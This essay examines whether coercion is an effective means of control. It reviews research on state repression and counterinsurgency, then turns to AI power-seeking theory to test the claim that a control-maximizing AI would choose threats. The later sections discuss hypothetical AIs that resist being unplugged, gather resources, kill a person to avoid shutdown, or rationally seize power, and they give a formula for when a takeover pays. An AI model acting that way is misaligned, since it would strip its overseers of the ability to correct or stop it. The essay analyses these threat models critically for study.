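# Does coercion work, and would an AI built to maximize social control choose it?

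## What the claim says and what it would take to test it

Coercion means getting someone to act, or not to act, by threatening harm that depends on what they do. Parents, police forces, armies and kidnappers all use it. Political scientists have spent more than forty years measuring how well coercion works for governments facing protest or rebellion, with mixed results. In the debate over advanced AI, some people expect a system with the goal of controlling a population to rule by threats and cruelty because they think these methods are efficient.

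James Miller makes the claim in "AI Doomers Should Raise Hell", an essay on the forum LessWrong, dated 29 October 2025 in the site's index of posts on *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*. The essay is mainly about persuasion. Miller thinks warnings of human extinction have failed to move powerful people and warnings of lasting pain might do better. While arguing that a future of lasting pain is technically plausible, Miller suggests that coercion may be "a fundamentally effective optimization strategy" and that machine-learning systems might converge on it independently. (To optimize is to search for whatever scores highest on some measure.) Miller hedges these claims with "could" and "might" and offers little support for them: a thought experiment, the example of Cortés torturing the Aztecs, and a remark by Google co-founder Sergey Brin that AI models do better under threat.

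Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested Brin's remark in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*. They gave five models 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, 25 times each, with and without added lines such as a threat to punch the model or an offer of a trillion-dollar tip. Overall, neither threats nor tips made a meaningful difference. Results on single questions changed by up to 36 percentage points, but nobody could predict which questions would change. The models are now old, and the experiment concerns what people can get out of an AI by threatening it, whereas Miller's argument concerns what an AI could get out of people. Miller says the argument does not depend on Brin being right.

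### Three claims in one

Miller's suggestion contains three separate claims: that coercion works, that it works better than the alternatives at the same cost, and that an optimizer would find this out and act on it.

An optimizer chooses whatever scores best, so it would not necessarily choose coercion just because coercion works. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller can spend a fixed budget on threats and get 60 households in 100 to obey, or spend it on payments and get 80. Threats work in this example, but a system that optimizes for obedience would choose payments. A prediction that AI systems will converge on coercion therefore depends on coercion scoring better than other methods.

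However, methods usually have diminishing returns, so the best plan may be a mixture in which the last dollar spent on threats buys as much obedience as the last dollar spent on payments. That mixture could include coercion even though coercion does worse on average. But this conclusion is much weaker than Miller's, because it predicts some coercion but not how much.

Miller mentions another route, in which an AI learns from its training data that threats are an effective means of control. It could learn this even if it were false, because people write a great deal about threats and many believe they work. If the AI then measured its own results, it would have reason to keep the belief only if threats did work.

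### Coercion and its alternatives

A landlord whose tenants are about to form a union could try to stop them in several ways. Threatening to end union members' leases would be coercion. Locking the tenants out of their meeting room would be brute force, which means taking or preventing something directly, without needing the victim to choose to comply. Offering the chief organizer a year's free rent would be co-optation, which means buying loyalty with money, jobs, services or a share of power. Convincing the tenants that a union would leave them worse off, without threatening or paying them, would be persuasion. Repression is a government's use of violence, punishment or intimidation to hold on to power, as when a mayor who fears losing office to the tenants' movement sends police to arrest its leaders.

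The distinction between coercion and brute force comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his *Arms and Influence*. Brute force succeeds when someone uses it, while a threat succeeds best when nobody has to carry it out. In Schelling's example, a jail meant to keep criminals off the street is succeeding if it holds many prisoners, but one meant to frighten people out of crime is succeeding if it holds few. He adds that brute force can accomplish only what needs no collaboration. A police officer can knock a man out, but to get him to walk to jail, the officer has to use a hold that hurts until he moves his own legs.

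In practice, repression tends to target both people's capacity to challenge the government and their will to do so. Ritter and Conrad's *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* lists these among repression's aims. Arresting an organizer can serve both aims, since it stops that person from organizing and frightens the others.

Violence also differs in how its users choose their victims. Selective violence targets individuals for what someone believes they have done, as when soldiers shoot a man who an informer says planted a bomb. It can still kill innocent people if the informer lies. Indiscriminate violence targets people for where they live or what group they belong to, as when the soldiers shell the man's village instead. The difference matters because, as Schelling stresses, a threat needs an assurance that compliance will bring safety, and the victim has to believe it. A villager whose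 house may be shelled either way has no such reason to comply.

### Four meanings of "works"

People who disagree about whether repression works are often measuring different outcomes. An officer in charge of one district may want fewer attacks there next month. The general staff wants to win the conflict. The ruler wants the regime to survive, which it can do even after losing a war. Anyone who needs the population to work, pay taxes and report crimes without constant supervision wants willing cooperation over years.

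A policy can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Counterinsurgency, a government's effort to defeat an armed rebellion that lives among civilians, is an example. RAND's *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010) summarizes a comparison of 30 insurgencies between 1978 and 2008, of which governments won eight. The researchers found that governments did win intermediate phases of these wars through repression. But most of those phases were followed by the government's final defeat, as in Somalia, Burundi, Tajikistan and Kosovo, so a study that stopped at the end of the phase would have recorded a success.

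Forty years earlier, RAND researchers had concluded that coercion "discriminately applied", meaning carefully aimed, could secure a population's cooperation. The later study does not flatly contradict this, because it tested escalating repression and collective punishment and judged them by who won.

Winning is also hard to define. *Lessons from Modern Insurgencies* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013), a larger follow-up, drew objections from readers on this point. One of them, Robert C. Jones, complained that it counted a government as winning if it stayed in power and conceded nothing, even where the same grievances might bring a new rebellion every ten or twenty years. Another, John Fishel, brought up French Algeria. By Fishel's account, the French army had destroyed the rebellion inside the country, but the rebel leadership survived in Tunisia and Morocco, and once de Gaulle decided to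 end the war, the army had lost.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale. Davenport and Loyle, in *The States Must Be Crazy*, used police and FBI files to follow the campaign against the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist group founded in 1968 that wanted an independent country in the American South. Arrests and raids in July and August 1968 did not stop the group from acting again in late August and September. A mass arrest in March 1969 set off its longest run of protest, lasting until November. Measured by the week or the month, repression was failing. But after a raid in Mississippi in August 1971 the group was nearly finished, so over five years the campaign against it looks like a success. Davenport and Loyle doubt that the decline was simply a delayed effect of the earlier arrests. Geography matters as well. A Detroit police officer might have counted it as a victory when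 the group moved its headquarters to New Orleans in May 1970, but the move brought the group closer to the land it wanted.

### Who is doing the controlling

This debate, including Miller's essay, involves two different kinds of controller. One is a state, or some other group of people, that uses AI as a tool for watching and punishing. The other is a control-maximizing AI, a system whose own goal, given or acquired, is to make a population's behaviour conform to some target. An AI might also seek control only as a means to another goal, an idea called instrumental convergence.

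Evidence about repressive governments applies fairly directly to a state with AI tools, which is still the same kind of organization, with better information and perhaps fewer guards to pay. The evidence applies only partly to a control-maximizing AI. Research on how people respond to threats should still apply, because the targets would still be human, but research on why rulers make threats may not.

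Rulers and their agents often have reasons to repress that have little to do with results. Davenport and Loyle ask why governments keep repressing when the effect on dissent is so uncertain. In the case they studied, part of the answer was that particular officials were on a crusade against Black radicals. They also discuss the possibility that security agencies repress because their survival depends on it. If so, the amount of coercion in history is poor evidence that coercion is efficient, and an AI would be wrong to infer efficiency from it.

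An AI may also need different things from people than a government does. A government usually needs taxes, soldiers and labour. Brute force could be enough for an AI that wanted only to be left alone, but not for one that depended on human engineers.

### Why repression is hard to study

Governments tend to use more repression where they expect trouble. This means we can't tell whether repression works just by checking whether places with a lot of it had less unrest afterwards than places with little. If a district full of soldiers is restless, the soldiers may have caused the unrest, or the government may have sent them because the district was already restless.

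Deterred resistance also goes unrecorded, because newspapers don't report marches that nobody dared to hold. Schelling notes that Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, but that violence still made the Danes submit. A data set of violent events would show very little coercion there.

Ritter and Conrad explain how this affects the evidence. When a government finds and stops opponents before they act (preventive repression), the timid groups drop out and the most determined ones remain. Researchers then see repression alongside stubborn resistance and may conclude that repression does not deter, even though it has already deterred the timid groups. Other groups stay home merely because they expect a crackdown, leaving no dissent or repression to record.

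To get around this, Ritter and Conrad used rainfall. People are less likely to march in the rain, and Ritter and Conrad argue that orders to repress do not depend on rain. Rain therefore changes the amount of protest for reasons unrelated to the government's plans. To test whether dissent causes repression, they matched daily rainfall with protest and repression in African provinces from 1990 to 2012 and in American states from 1974 to 1995. *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (Ritter and Monroe 2024), a correction by the same two authors, fixed two statistical errors and did not change the conclusions. In the corrected African figures, a simple comparison shows that one more dissent event is associated with a rise of 0.233 in the measure of repression. With the rainfall method, the link disappears in non-democracies (0.002), where preventive repression is more likely, and remains in democracies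 (0.271).

The result for non-democracies fits the theory well, but the result for democracies deserves more caution. In the corrected tables, dissent is slightly higher on rainier days in African democracies and in the American states, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rain keeps people at home.

The same problem affects the reverse question, whether repression reduces dissent. Paul, in *Paths to victory*, explains that the larger RAND study found "strong evidence against" a practice when a greater share of losing than of winning campaigns had used it. But a government may turn brutal because it is losing. And by Jones's reading of the study's rules, only conflicts with more than 1,000 deaths qualified, so a rebellion that the police put down in its first month was not counted. Both problems would make coercion look less effective than it is. Coercion can also look more effective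 than it is, if governments prefer to repress groups that were too weak to last anyway.

Counting published findings does not solve the problem. *Backlash*, a preliminary draft by Ritter, Sun and Tyson (2025), reviews 91 articles. Of the 58 that looked at protest or violence, 35 found that repression increased it and 15 identified conditions under which repression deterred it. However, the researchers found many of the articles by searching for the words "backlash" and "backfire", which probably tilts the count toward backlash, a rise in resistance caused by repression. They also point out that an increase in protest after a crackdown counts as backlash only if the protest would not have grown anyway.

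Miller's claim most needs a comparison between coercion and its alternatives, but governments seldom try one method at a time. Only two of the eight winners in RAND's first study, Turkey and Croatia, used escalating repression in the decisive phase, and both combined it with a much larger number of practices that the researchers rated as good. Hazelton (2021), in *Bullets Not Ballots*, argues instead that brutality did win famous counterinsurgencies, among them Malaya, Greece and El Salvador. But Hazelton's winners also bought off rival elites. On either account, governments combined coercion with other methods, so we can't tell from a war's outcome alone what the coercion contributed.

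## Theories of when punishment produces obedience

A threat depends on a promise of safety for those who comply, but people who make threats seldom state that promise. In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gives the example "One more step and I shoot", which works as a threat only because it implies "And if you stop I won't". He also describes hinting at his anger to get one of his children to behave, only for another to ruin the threat by pointing out, "Daddy's mad already", which implied that behaving could no longer prevent his anger.

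### A rule for obedience

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher of law, held that people commit a crime when the profit from it outweighs the pain of the punishment. Schelling's point calls for a correction, because what matters is how much extra pain the crime brings. Let b be what a person gains by resisting and F the harm of the punishment. Let p be the chance of punishment for someone who resists, and q the chance of punishment for someone who obeys. Resisting is then worth b − pF, and obeying is worth −qF. The person obeys if

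(p − q)F > b.

An invented example shows how much depends on q. Suppose an army can hardly tell who is helping the rebels, so it punishes 30 percent of those who help and 25 percent of those who don't. The difference is 0.05, so F has to exceed 20b before anyone has a reason to obey. An army with good informants might punish 90 percent of the helpers and 5 percent of the others, in which case F only has to exceed about 1.2b. The first army must be roughly seventeen times as harsh to get the same obedience, and its obedient subjects still expect to lose five times what they could have gained by resisting.

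If people are as likely to be punished when they obey as when they disobey, punishment gives them no reason to obey, however severe it is. An AI or a general who considers only severity would miss this.

The rule is crude because it assumes that people know their own risks and calculate whether to obey. It also treats b as fixed, although soldiers who burn a man's house may well raise b by making him want revenge. Finally, it implies that doubling the gap between p and q has the same effect as doubling F, but research on how people respond to the certainty and severity of punishment gives reasons to doubt this.

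### Making safety believable

Some demands make the promise of safety harder to believe. Schelling distinguishes between threats meant to keep people from starting something and threats meant to make them do something, which he calls compellence. When a soldier guards a line, people can see each day that those who stay back aren't harmed. But a soldier who says "move back a mile or I shoot" also has to convince people that a demand for a second mile won't follow, which is hard to prove in advance. Demands to do something are also often less clear than a demand like "leave me alone," since a word like "cooperate" could mean almost anything.

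This matters for anyone who wants broad control. Villagers can easily understand an order not to attack a convoy, but if the army wants them to inform on their cousins, they don't know how many names will be enough.

*When Do Threats Work?* (Pauly 2025), the introduction to a book about efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, describes a further difficulty called the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise to spare a target that obeys less believable. A government that masses troops on a border shows that it can attack, but it also looks as if it has already decided to. In terms of the rule, efforts to raise p tend to raise q as well, at least in the target's mind. Pauly adds that a target may face several demands or several enemies at once, so giving in to one of them does not end the pain. Giving in can also reveal secrets that invite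 new demands.

In one of Pauly's cases, Iraq in the 1990s, the country's leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose defiance. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, after the United States and Britain had privately shown Muammar Qaddafi how much they already knew, so that he could admit to it without revealing anything new. Eight years later American and British air power helped to topple him, which probably made it harder for other governments to believe promises that they wouldn't be punished if they complied. Assurance is a matter of degree, though. By Pauly's account, Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 under threat, when nobody had tried to reassure it, but only partly.

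Pauly also cites counts in which American threats against other states succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time. These figures probably understate the power of threats, because they leave out governments that complied before the United States had to threaten them. Even so, they suggest that a state needs more than strength for its threats to succeed.

### Kalyvas on knowing whom to punish

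Unlike a state threatening another state, an army fighting rebels who live among civilians often does not know whom it is threatening. Kalyvas bases his theory of civil war on this problem in *The Logic of Violence*.

The theory starts from the claim that most villagers want to survive and will help whichever side controls the village. That side can punish them and shield them from its enemy. Kalyvas gives the example of South Vietnamese peasants whom the government forcibly moved into refugee camps. Many resented the move so much that they came to sympathize with the Vietcong, the communist rebels, yet most of the refugees cooperated with the authorities and the camps never became a security problem. Their behavior depended more on who was in charge than on whom they liked. Threats are only part of the explanation, because the side in control can also watch, pay and protect people. Kalyvas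 thinks violence matters more through these indirect routes than directly.

Full control takes more soldiers than armies usually have. In one part of the occupied Soviet Union, the Germans had fewer than 1,700 men for security duties in an area of 43,000 square miles with more than 1,500 villages and collective farms. An army that can't be everywhere uses violence to deter people from helping the other side. Kalyvas argues that this works if the violence is selective, because people can then stay safe by refusing to help. But the army needs villagers to name those who do help, and villagers will do so only where the army can protect them afterwards. So an army tends to have the least information where it most needs it.

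Selective violence can be carried out on a large scale. By one estimate, the Vietcong singled out and assassinated as many as 50,000 people in a decade and a half. In the theory, people's response depends on whether they believe the violence is selective. An army could kill a few isolated individuals at random and claim they were traitors, and if the neighbours believed it, they would respond as though the army had identified real traitors.

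An army that doesn't know who its opponents are can punish people by where they live instead. In March 1944 the Germans in Greece announced that after any act of sabotage they would hang three residents of the nearest village, unless someone arrested the saboteurs within 48 hours or the villagers could prove that they had actively discouraged the sabotage. The Germans were treating the village as if it were one person. A village that could control its saboteurs had a way to stay safe, so p could be well above q for the village as a whole. But if the saboteurs came from somewhere else, or had guns when the villagers did not, the villagers had no way to comply.

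Kalyvas thinks this second situation is typical and that indiscriminate violence is therefore counterproductive in civil wars, where the other side can offer people protection. But he allows that random terror may work for a dictator who has no armed rival, because people then have nowhere to go and may become passive. This fits the rule. When p equals q, people obey only if b is below zero, meaning that resistance isn't worth the trouble even without punishment, which may well be true when resistance is hopeless. But a passive population is useful mainly to a ruler who just wants to stay in office, and less useful to one who needs people to work hard and report crimes.

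Kalyvas calls the claim that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive a conjecture, because nobody had made controlled comparisons of what happens with and without such violence. Some testimony suggests the opposite. One Vietcong cadre said the movement was strongest in villages the government had not shelled and weaker where shells fell often.

Kalyvas argues that armies keep using indiscriminate violence, even if it backfires, because it takes far fewer resources than finding out who is guilty. Siroky and Dzutsati (2015), in *The Empire Strikes Back*, offer some support for the idea that armies use it when they lack information. They studied Russian operations in the districts of the North Caucasus from 2000 to 2011. Indiscriminate violence was more likely in forested districts, where satellite surveillance is less effective, and in districts with one predominant local ethnic group,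 where informers are harder to recruit. These findings help explain why armies resort to indiscriminate violence but don't show how well it works.

### How shelling can recruit rebels

In theory, rebel leaders should have trouble finding followers. If a rebellion wins independence or land reform, everyone benefits, including those who stayed home, while those who fought take the risks. Each person therefore does best by letting others fight, which economists call free riding.

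Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, point out that this reasoning assumes staying home is safe. When an army shells whole villages, people who stay neutral are also in danger, and they may join the rebels to lower their risk. Shelling meant to deter rebellion can therefore help the rebels recruit.

Kalyvas and Kocher go further and argue that innocent people can face more danger than rebels. Rebels get warnings of raids and have safe houses, escape routes and stores of food. A Greek villager recalled a German raid that caught exactly the men who had nothing to do with the partisans, because the men who did usually slept outside the village. Similarly, at El Mozote in El Salvador, the army massacred the people who had stayed. Most of the inhabitants had already left, and some of them had joined the rebels or sided with the government.

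In such places q is higher than p, and the rule runs backwards. Suppose a young man has a 25 percent chance of death at home and a 20 percent chance with the rebels, and that he dislikes rebel life enough to make b equal to −1. He stays home as long as F is below 20. Above 20 he joins, and any further increase in F only strengthens his reason for joining. (These numbers are invented too.)

Kalyvas and Kocher acknowledge that cases like these are anecdotal, so they also analyse two datasets. One covers a region of Greece during its civil war, and the other comes from the Phoenix Program, which targeted individual members of the Vietcong in Vietnam. Even in the Phoenix Program, they find that the risk of staying out approached the risk of taking part. So a campaign can be meant to be selective and still leave p and q close together.

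The argument applies only where rebels can protect people. The Vietcong could even use the government's shelling to punish villagers who evaded Vietcong taxes, by forcing them to stay in hamlets that the army was bombarding. Where rebels are too weak to offer protection, people flee, as they did in Darfur, or go over to the government, as some did in Guatemala and Peru. Kalyvas and Kocher also recognize a puzzle in their account. If staying home were more dangerous than joining the rebels, nearly everyone should join, but that never happens.

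### Zhukov's case for overwhelming violence

Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, argues that indiscriminate violence can succeed if there is enough of it. The model has a government, a rebel group and civilians who begin neutral. Both armed sides need taxes, supplies, labour and information from the civilians. The civilians want to survive and will support whichever side is safer to support, or neither.

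Each side therefore tries to make it more dangerous to support the other, and each answers the other's violence with more of its own. Zhukov calls this outbidding. The side with worse information has to escalate more because, in Zhukov's words, "violence is a substitute for information". In Zhukov's example, the rebels hit three government supporters with every four bullets, while the government hits only one rebel supporter with every four. The government has to fire three times as many bullets as the rebels to do equal harm to the other side's supporters, and many of the extra bullets may hit people who support neither side.

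If neither side had limits, this escalation could go on forever. But ammunition runs out, and laws and norms hold some armies back. Suppose the rebels can fire at most 100 bullets a month, which hit 75 government supporters, and the government needs 300 bullets to hit as many rebel supporters. (The ratio is Zhukov's, but the monthly figures are only an illustration.) If the government can fire more than 300, rebel supporters die faster than government supporters, civilians stop helping the rebels, and the rebels can't replace their losses. If it can't reach 300, its violence only provokes more violence. Neither side knows the other's limit beforehand, so each learns it by fighting.

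In Zhukov's model, repression raises resistance up to a threshold and lowers it beyond that. Zhukov concludes that backlash happens when governments repress too little, and supports the model with data from Chechnya and dozens of countries.

Zhukov's argument is compatible with Schelling's, even though a government that fires indiscriminately seems to offer nobody any safety. Zhukov assumes that each side's supporters suffer only from the other side's violence, while neutral people suffer from both. A frightened villager can therefore still escape the government's bullets by joining the government's side. Schelling's promise of safety remains, but villagers now have to take sides to get it rather than just stay quiet. The assumption is reasonable for a militia whose members live in a guarded compound. It is much less reasonable for a secret informer in a village under artillery fire, whom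 the shells can kill as easily as anyone else. If the army can't spare its supporters, more shelling gives nobody a reason to support it.

In the model, the government also defeats rebels partly by brute force. If rebels die faster than they can recruit, they lose whether or not anyone fears the government.

This model supports Miller's claim that coercion is efficient less than the title suggests. Zhukov assumes that civilians try to avoid the worst thing that could happen to them, and infers that penalties should move them more than rewards. Because the model starts from this assumption, it can't be evidence that threats work better than payments. Zhukov also writes that the most efficient coercion "hardly requires any violence at all". If the government in the example learned to hit two rebel supporters with every four bullets, it would need to fire 150 bullets instead of 300. Zhukov therefore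 expects governments to want secret police and surveillance, and to keep them after the war ends.

### What fear costs the ruler

Political scientists often treat repression as less expensive than concessions. In a review of the research, *The Strategic Use of State Repression and Political Violence*, deMeritt (2016) gives the usual reasoning that concessions to protesters take time and money, whereas a government already has police and soldiers it can send out. The review also reports that the effect of repression on dissent remains unclear, so it is hard to say what a government gains from it. Repression may also be more expensive than it looks.

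The more people fear a ruler, the less he can find out about who really supports him, because frightened people will praise him whatever they think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The ruler has to worry about everyone, including his own ministers. Wintrobe's dictators respond by buying loyalty as well as repressing, and they often pay their key supporters more than would seem necessary. A ruler who can't tell loyal subjects from disloyal ones will also punish some of the loyal ones, which raises q.

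A ruler who relies on punishment also has to worry about the people who carry it out, because anyone strong enough to arrest a thousand people for him is strong enough to threaten him. The political scientist Milan Svolik argues in *Contracting on Violence* (2013) that rulers who need soldiers to hold down the population have to give them weapons, money and influence, which the soldiers can use against the ruler. In Svolik's model, the army is most likely to intervene in politics when the threat from the population is moderate, because the ruler can keep the army weak if the threat is small, and the army gets what it wants without a coup if the threat is very large.

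Guards also have to be willing to carry out their orders. Scott Tyson examines this problem in *The Agency Problem Underlying Repression* (2018). An officer ordered to fire on a crowd may hold back if the regime looks likely to fall, for fear of a trial under the next government. If enough officers hold back, the regime falls. As deMeritt notes, other people can therefore deter a ruler's agents even when they can't deter the ruler. Agents may also commit abuses that nobody ordered.

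Russia's government has faced both problems in the North Caucasus. According to Siroky and Dzutsati, it keeps order in Chechnya by backing Ramzan Kadyrov, a former rebel whom it can't fully control. Elsewhere in the region, it brings in large police forces from other parts of Russia because it doesn't trust the local police with some tasks, however well it pays them.

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman think many rulers have chosen another method because of these drawbacks. In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), they argue that dictatorships built on mass terror have largely given way to ones that manipulate information. The new kind of autocrat wants people to believe that the government is competent. Most of the public can't judge this directly, but a better-informed elite can, so the ruler buys the elite's silence or censors what it says. Open brutality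 would undermine that belief, because it suggests that the ruler has something to fear. Guriev and Treisman report that recent autocrats use less political violence, try harder to hide the repression that remains, and give speeches about economic performance instead of speeches meant to frighten.

Informational autocracies still use coercion. They still imprison journalists, often on charges such as tax evasion. But coercion plays a smaller role, protecting a story that most people accept without being threatened. Violence may also have declined for other reasons, such as foreign pressure or richer and better-educated populations, so the trend is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it.

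### Technology and preventive repression

Digital technology could reduce the harm a government suffers from lacking information about its people, and perhaps the money it spends on guards, but it also helps the opposition. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out which effect is stronger.

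Their model has a government and an opposition group. The government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, which determines S, the chance that it stops the group from organizing. The opposition chooses how much effort to put into mobilizing people, which determines G, the chance that it brings down the government if it does organize. The government therefore falls with probability (1 − S)G. Effort takes resources, and better technology reduces the resources both sides need for the same effort. For example, protesters can find each other more easily with phones, which also make them easier for the police to find.

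If the government expects the opposition to work harder, it represses more, because it has more to lose by letting the group organize. The opposition, however, works less when it expects more repression, because its work is more likely to come to nothing. Better technology therefore gives the government two reasons to repress more, because repression takes fewer resources and the opposition is more dangerous. It also gives the opposition a reason to work harder, but the repression it expects is a reason to work less.

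It follows that preventive repression always rises with technology in this model, and so does the chance that the government stops opponents early. Whether the government becomes safer overall is uncertain. Suppose S rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while G rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The chance that the government falls goes from 10 percent to 9 percent. If G rises to 0.4 instead, the chance goes up to 12 percent. (These figures are illustrative.)

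More surprisingly, technology that helps only the opposition, such as a new messaging app that gives the police no new way to spy, also increases preventive repression, because the government reacts to the stronger threat. The government is still worse off, and would have blocked the app if it could. Dragu and Lupu expect that governments able to allow some technologies and ban others will hold on to power more easily than those that must allow them all.

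The model also means that we can't judge the effect of technology by looking only at protest movements that developed, because this leaves out the ones that the police stopped early. Ritter and Conrad make a similar point about deterred groups. Fewer shootings of protesters could mean that a government has become gentler, or that it no longer lets protests happen.

However, Dragu and Lupu leave out backlash. In their model, more repression always lowers the opposition's effort, and nobody gets angry or joins the opposition because the police arrested their innocent brother. So we can't use the model to judge whether preventive repression backfires. Preventive repression also isn't always coercion. Detaining an organizer can stop a march by brute force, even if it frightens nobody else. Such a success would show that surveillance and detention work, but not that threats do.

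### Where the predictions differ

Kalyvas and Zhukov agree that accurate punishment works better than inaccurate punishment, but they disagree about what an army can achieve without accuracy. If an army shells villages more and more heavily without learning anything new about who the rebels are, Kalyvas and Kocher's argument implies that the rebels will keep gaining recruits as long as they can protect people. Zhukov expects rebel attacks to rise and then collapse. Data on light or moderate shelling can't settle the disagreement because both sides predict more resistance there, nor can data on very weak rebels, because both sides predict that such rebels will lose.

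The theories also differ on what a government will do with better information. Zhukov expects it to need less violence, while Dragu and Lupu expect it to use more preventive repression. Both could be right if the government replaces shelling with cameras and short detentions. A researcher who counts deaths may then report that repression is falling, while one who counts arrests or blocked websites may report that it is rising.

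Guriev and Treisman differ from the other theorists on why people in some dictatorships don't openly oppose the ruler. If they are right, many citizens should still say they support the ruler when they answer anonymously, and their support should drop when they learn how the government has really performed. If fear keeps people quiet, anonymity should instead reveal hidden opposition.

Theories also disagree about what happens when the threats stop. Zhukov predicts that resistance can return whenever a government dismantles its police state, even long after a crushing victory. He points to the violence in Chechnya in the 1990s, which followed two centuries of Russian and Soviet efforts to suppress resistance there. Kalyvas expects long control to also change whom people support. Young men join the only army they have known, and their families then support it because their sons are in it.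 If he is right, some of the obedience should outlast the threat that produced it.

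## The argument that a control-seeking AI would choose coercion

Miller's suggestion that AI systems might converge on coercion resembles an older argument that they would converge on seeking power. That argument rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, such as resources and power, because these are useful for almost any goal. Its proponents wrote much less about how an AI would get power than about why it would seek it, so their argument supports Miller's only if coercion is the best way to get power.

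### From a chess robot to a theorem

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) used the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, since an unplugged robot wins no games. It would also try to get computing power and money, and its goal would give it no reason to care whom it hurt in the process. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) lists the ways such a system might take resources from others: "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The list isn't ranked, and some of the items aren't coercion. If the robot kills a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, for example, it uses brute force rather than coercion, because it doesn't need the roboticist to decide anything.

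The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the best-known version of the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. Almost any agent, even one that only wants to count grains of sand, has reasons to survive, keep its present goals, think better, improve its technology and gather resources. Bostrom adds that we can predict these aims in a superintelligent agent, but "not the specific actions" it would take to pursue them. On this account, it could use either kindness or cruelty. It might promote human welfare for as long as that served its goal, then turn on people once it expected to do better by destroying them.

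*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this idea. Its agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. At 0 it looks only one step ahead, and near 1 it cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. The agent's power in a state is roughly how much reward it could collect from there, averaged over many possible goals.

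In a simplified version of their example, one path leads to permanent shutdown and another leads to a hallway from which the agent can settle in either of two rooms. If shutdown and the two rooms each have a random reward between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 1/2 on average, while the better room is worth 2/3. Three different rewards can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and in four of them the highest reward is in a room, so a far-sighted agent avoids shutdown. The theorems extend this kind of counting to much larger environments.

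The example includes no one the agent could threaten. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, but they say they "do not yet formally understand" when seeking power means disempowering others. An agent could also want the ability to coerce people but still find that paying them works better, just as an army gives a ruler more options even if he never uses it.

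### Objections to the theorems

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the second and third don't follow from the first. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Miller's claim also requires that the AI would choose coercion over other ways of gaining power, much as a bank robber could choose to threaten the cashier instead of tunnelling into the vault at night.

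Thorstad also raises three objections to the theorems themselves. First, they mostly concern avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, which an agent that wanted to save the whales would do too. Second, if designers added a huge network of harmless states that the agent could never leave, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, the same counting would imply that most reward functions favour going there. So either designers have an easy way to keep an AI harmless, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an AI will want. Third, swapping rewards between states doesn't tell us how likely an AI is to have each set of goals, which depends on how training shapes them. If someone would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, we don't call this lucky just because the reverse preference is possible.

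Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a reply that avoids some of these problems. Tarsney defines power by the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, and with what probabilities. If one position gives a wider range in every direction than another, any agent that maximizes its expected success and cares about outcomes at all will prefer the first. This result doesn't depend on counting states, so the Dreamland objection doesn't apply.

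But real choices are seldom so clear. Two agents may disagree about which position is more powerful if one likes most outcomes and mainly wants protection from the few bad ones, while the other dislikes most outcomes and wants a better chance at the few good ones. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals we don't know. The prediction that agents will seek power is strongest when they have a good chance at nearly absolute power, which would tempt almost any of them unless they had to give up a lot to get it or were already doing well.

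Even absolute power doesn't have to involve coercion. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each of them can get any pizza they like without threatening anyone. When people want different things and won't defer, one person's power limits another's. Tarsney leaves open when an agent would have reason to disempower others.

### When seizing power is worth it

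Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, sets out what it would take for an AI to seize power rationally. The AI has to make plans, act on them and consider plans for gaining power. It also has to care about consequences over a long enough period. For example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to use any computers it steals. Finally, the AI has to prefer its best plan for seizing power to its best alternative.

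Carlsmith illustrates this last condition with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with even odds of getting away with it, and would then have to live on the run. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how much she likes her present life. We can write this as a rule. Let s be the chance of success, V the value of what she gains, I her dislike of what she has to do, L the loss if she fails, and N the value of carrying on as normal. She steals if

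s(V − I) − (1 − s)L > N.

Suppose V is 10, I is 2, L is 6 and N is 4. With even odds, stealing is worth only 1, so she keeps her job. If her chance of success rises to 95 percent, stealing is worth 7.3, and she steals. (Carlsmith gives no formula, and these values are invented.)

An AI that could easily take over the world would be in a position like the second one, or a stronger one. It would have little reason to fear failure, and it would have so many ways to succeed that it could avoid any it disliked. Even a slight preference for having the power would then be enough to make it try. Carlsmith points out that the classic argument gets much of its force from this extreme case, which other powerful AIs and human precautions might prevent.

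In Carlsmith's terms, coercion is one possible path to power. Having many such paths gives an AI more reason to take over, but makes it less clear that it would use threats.

### Trade or predation

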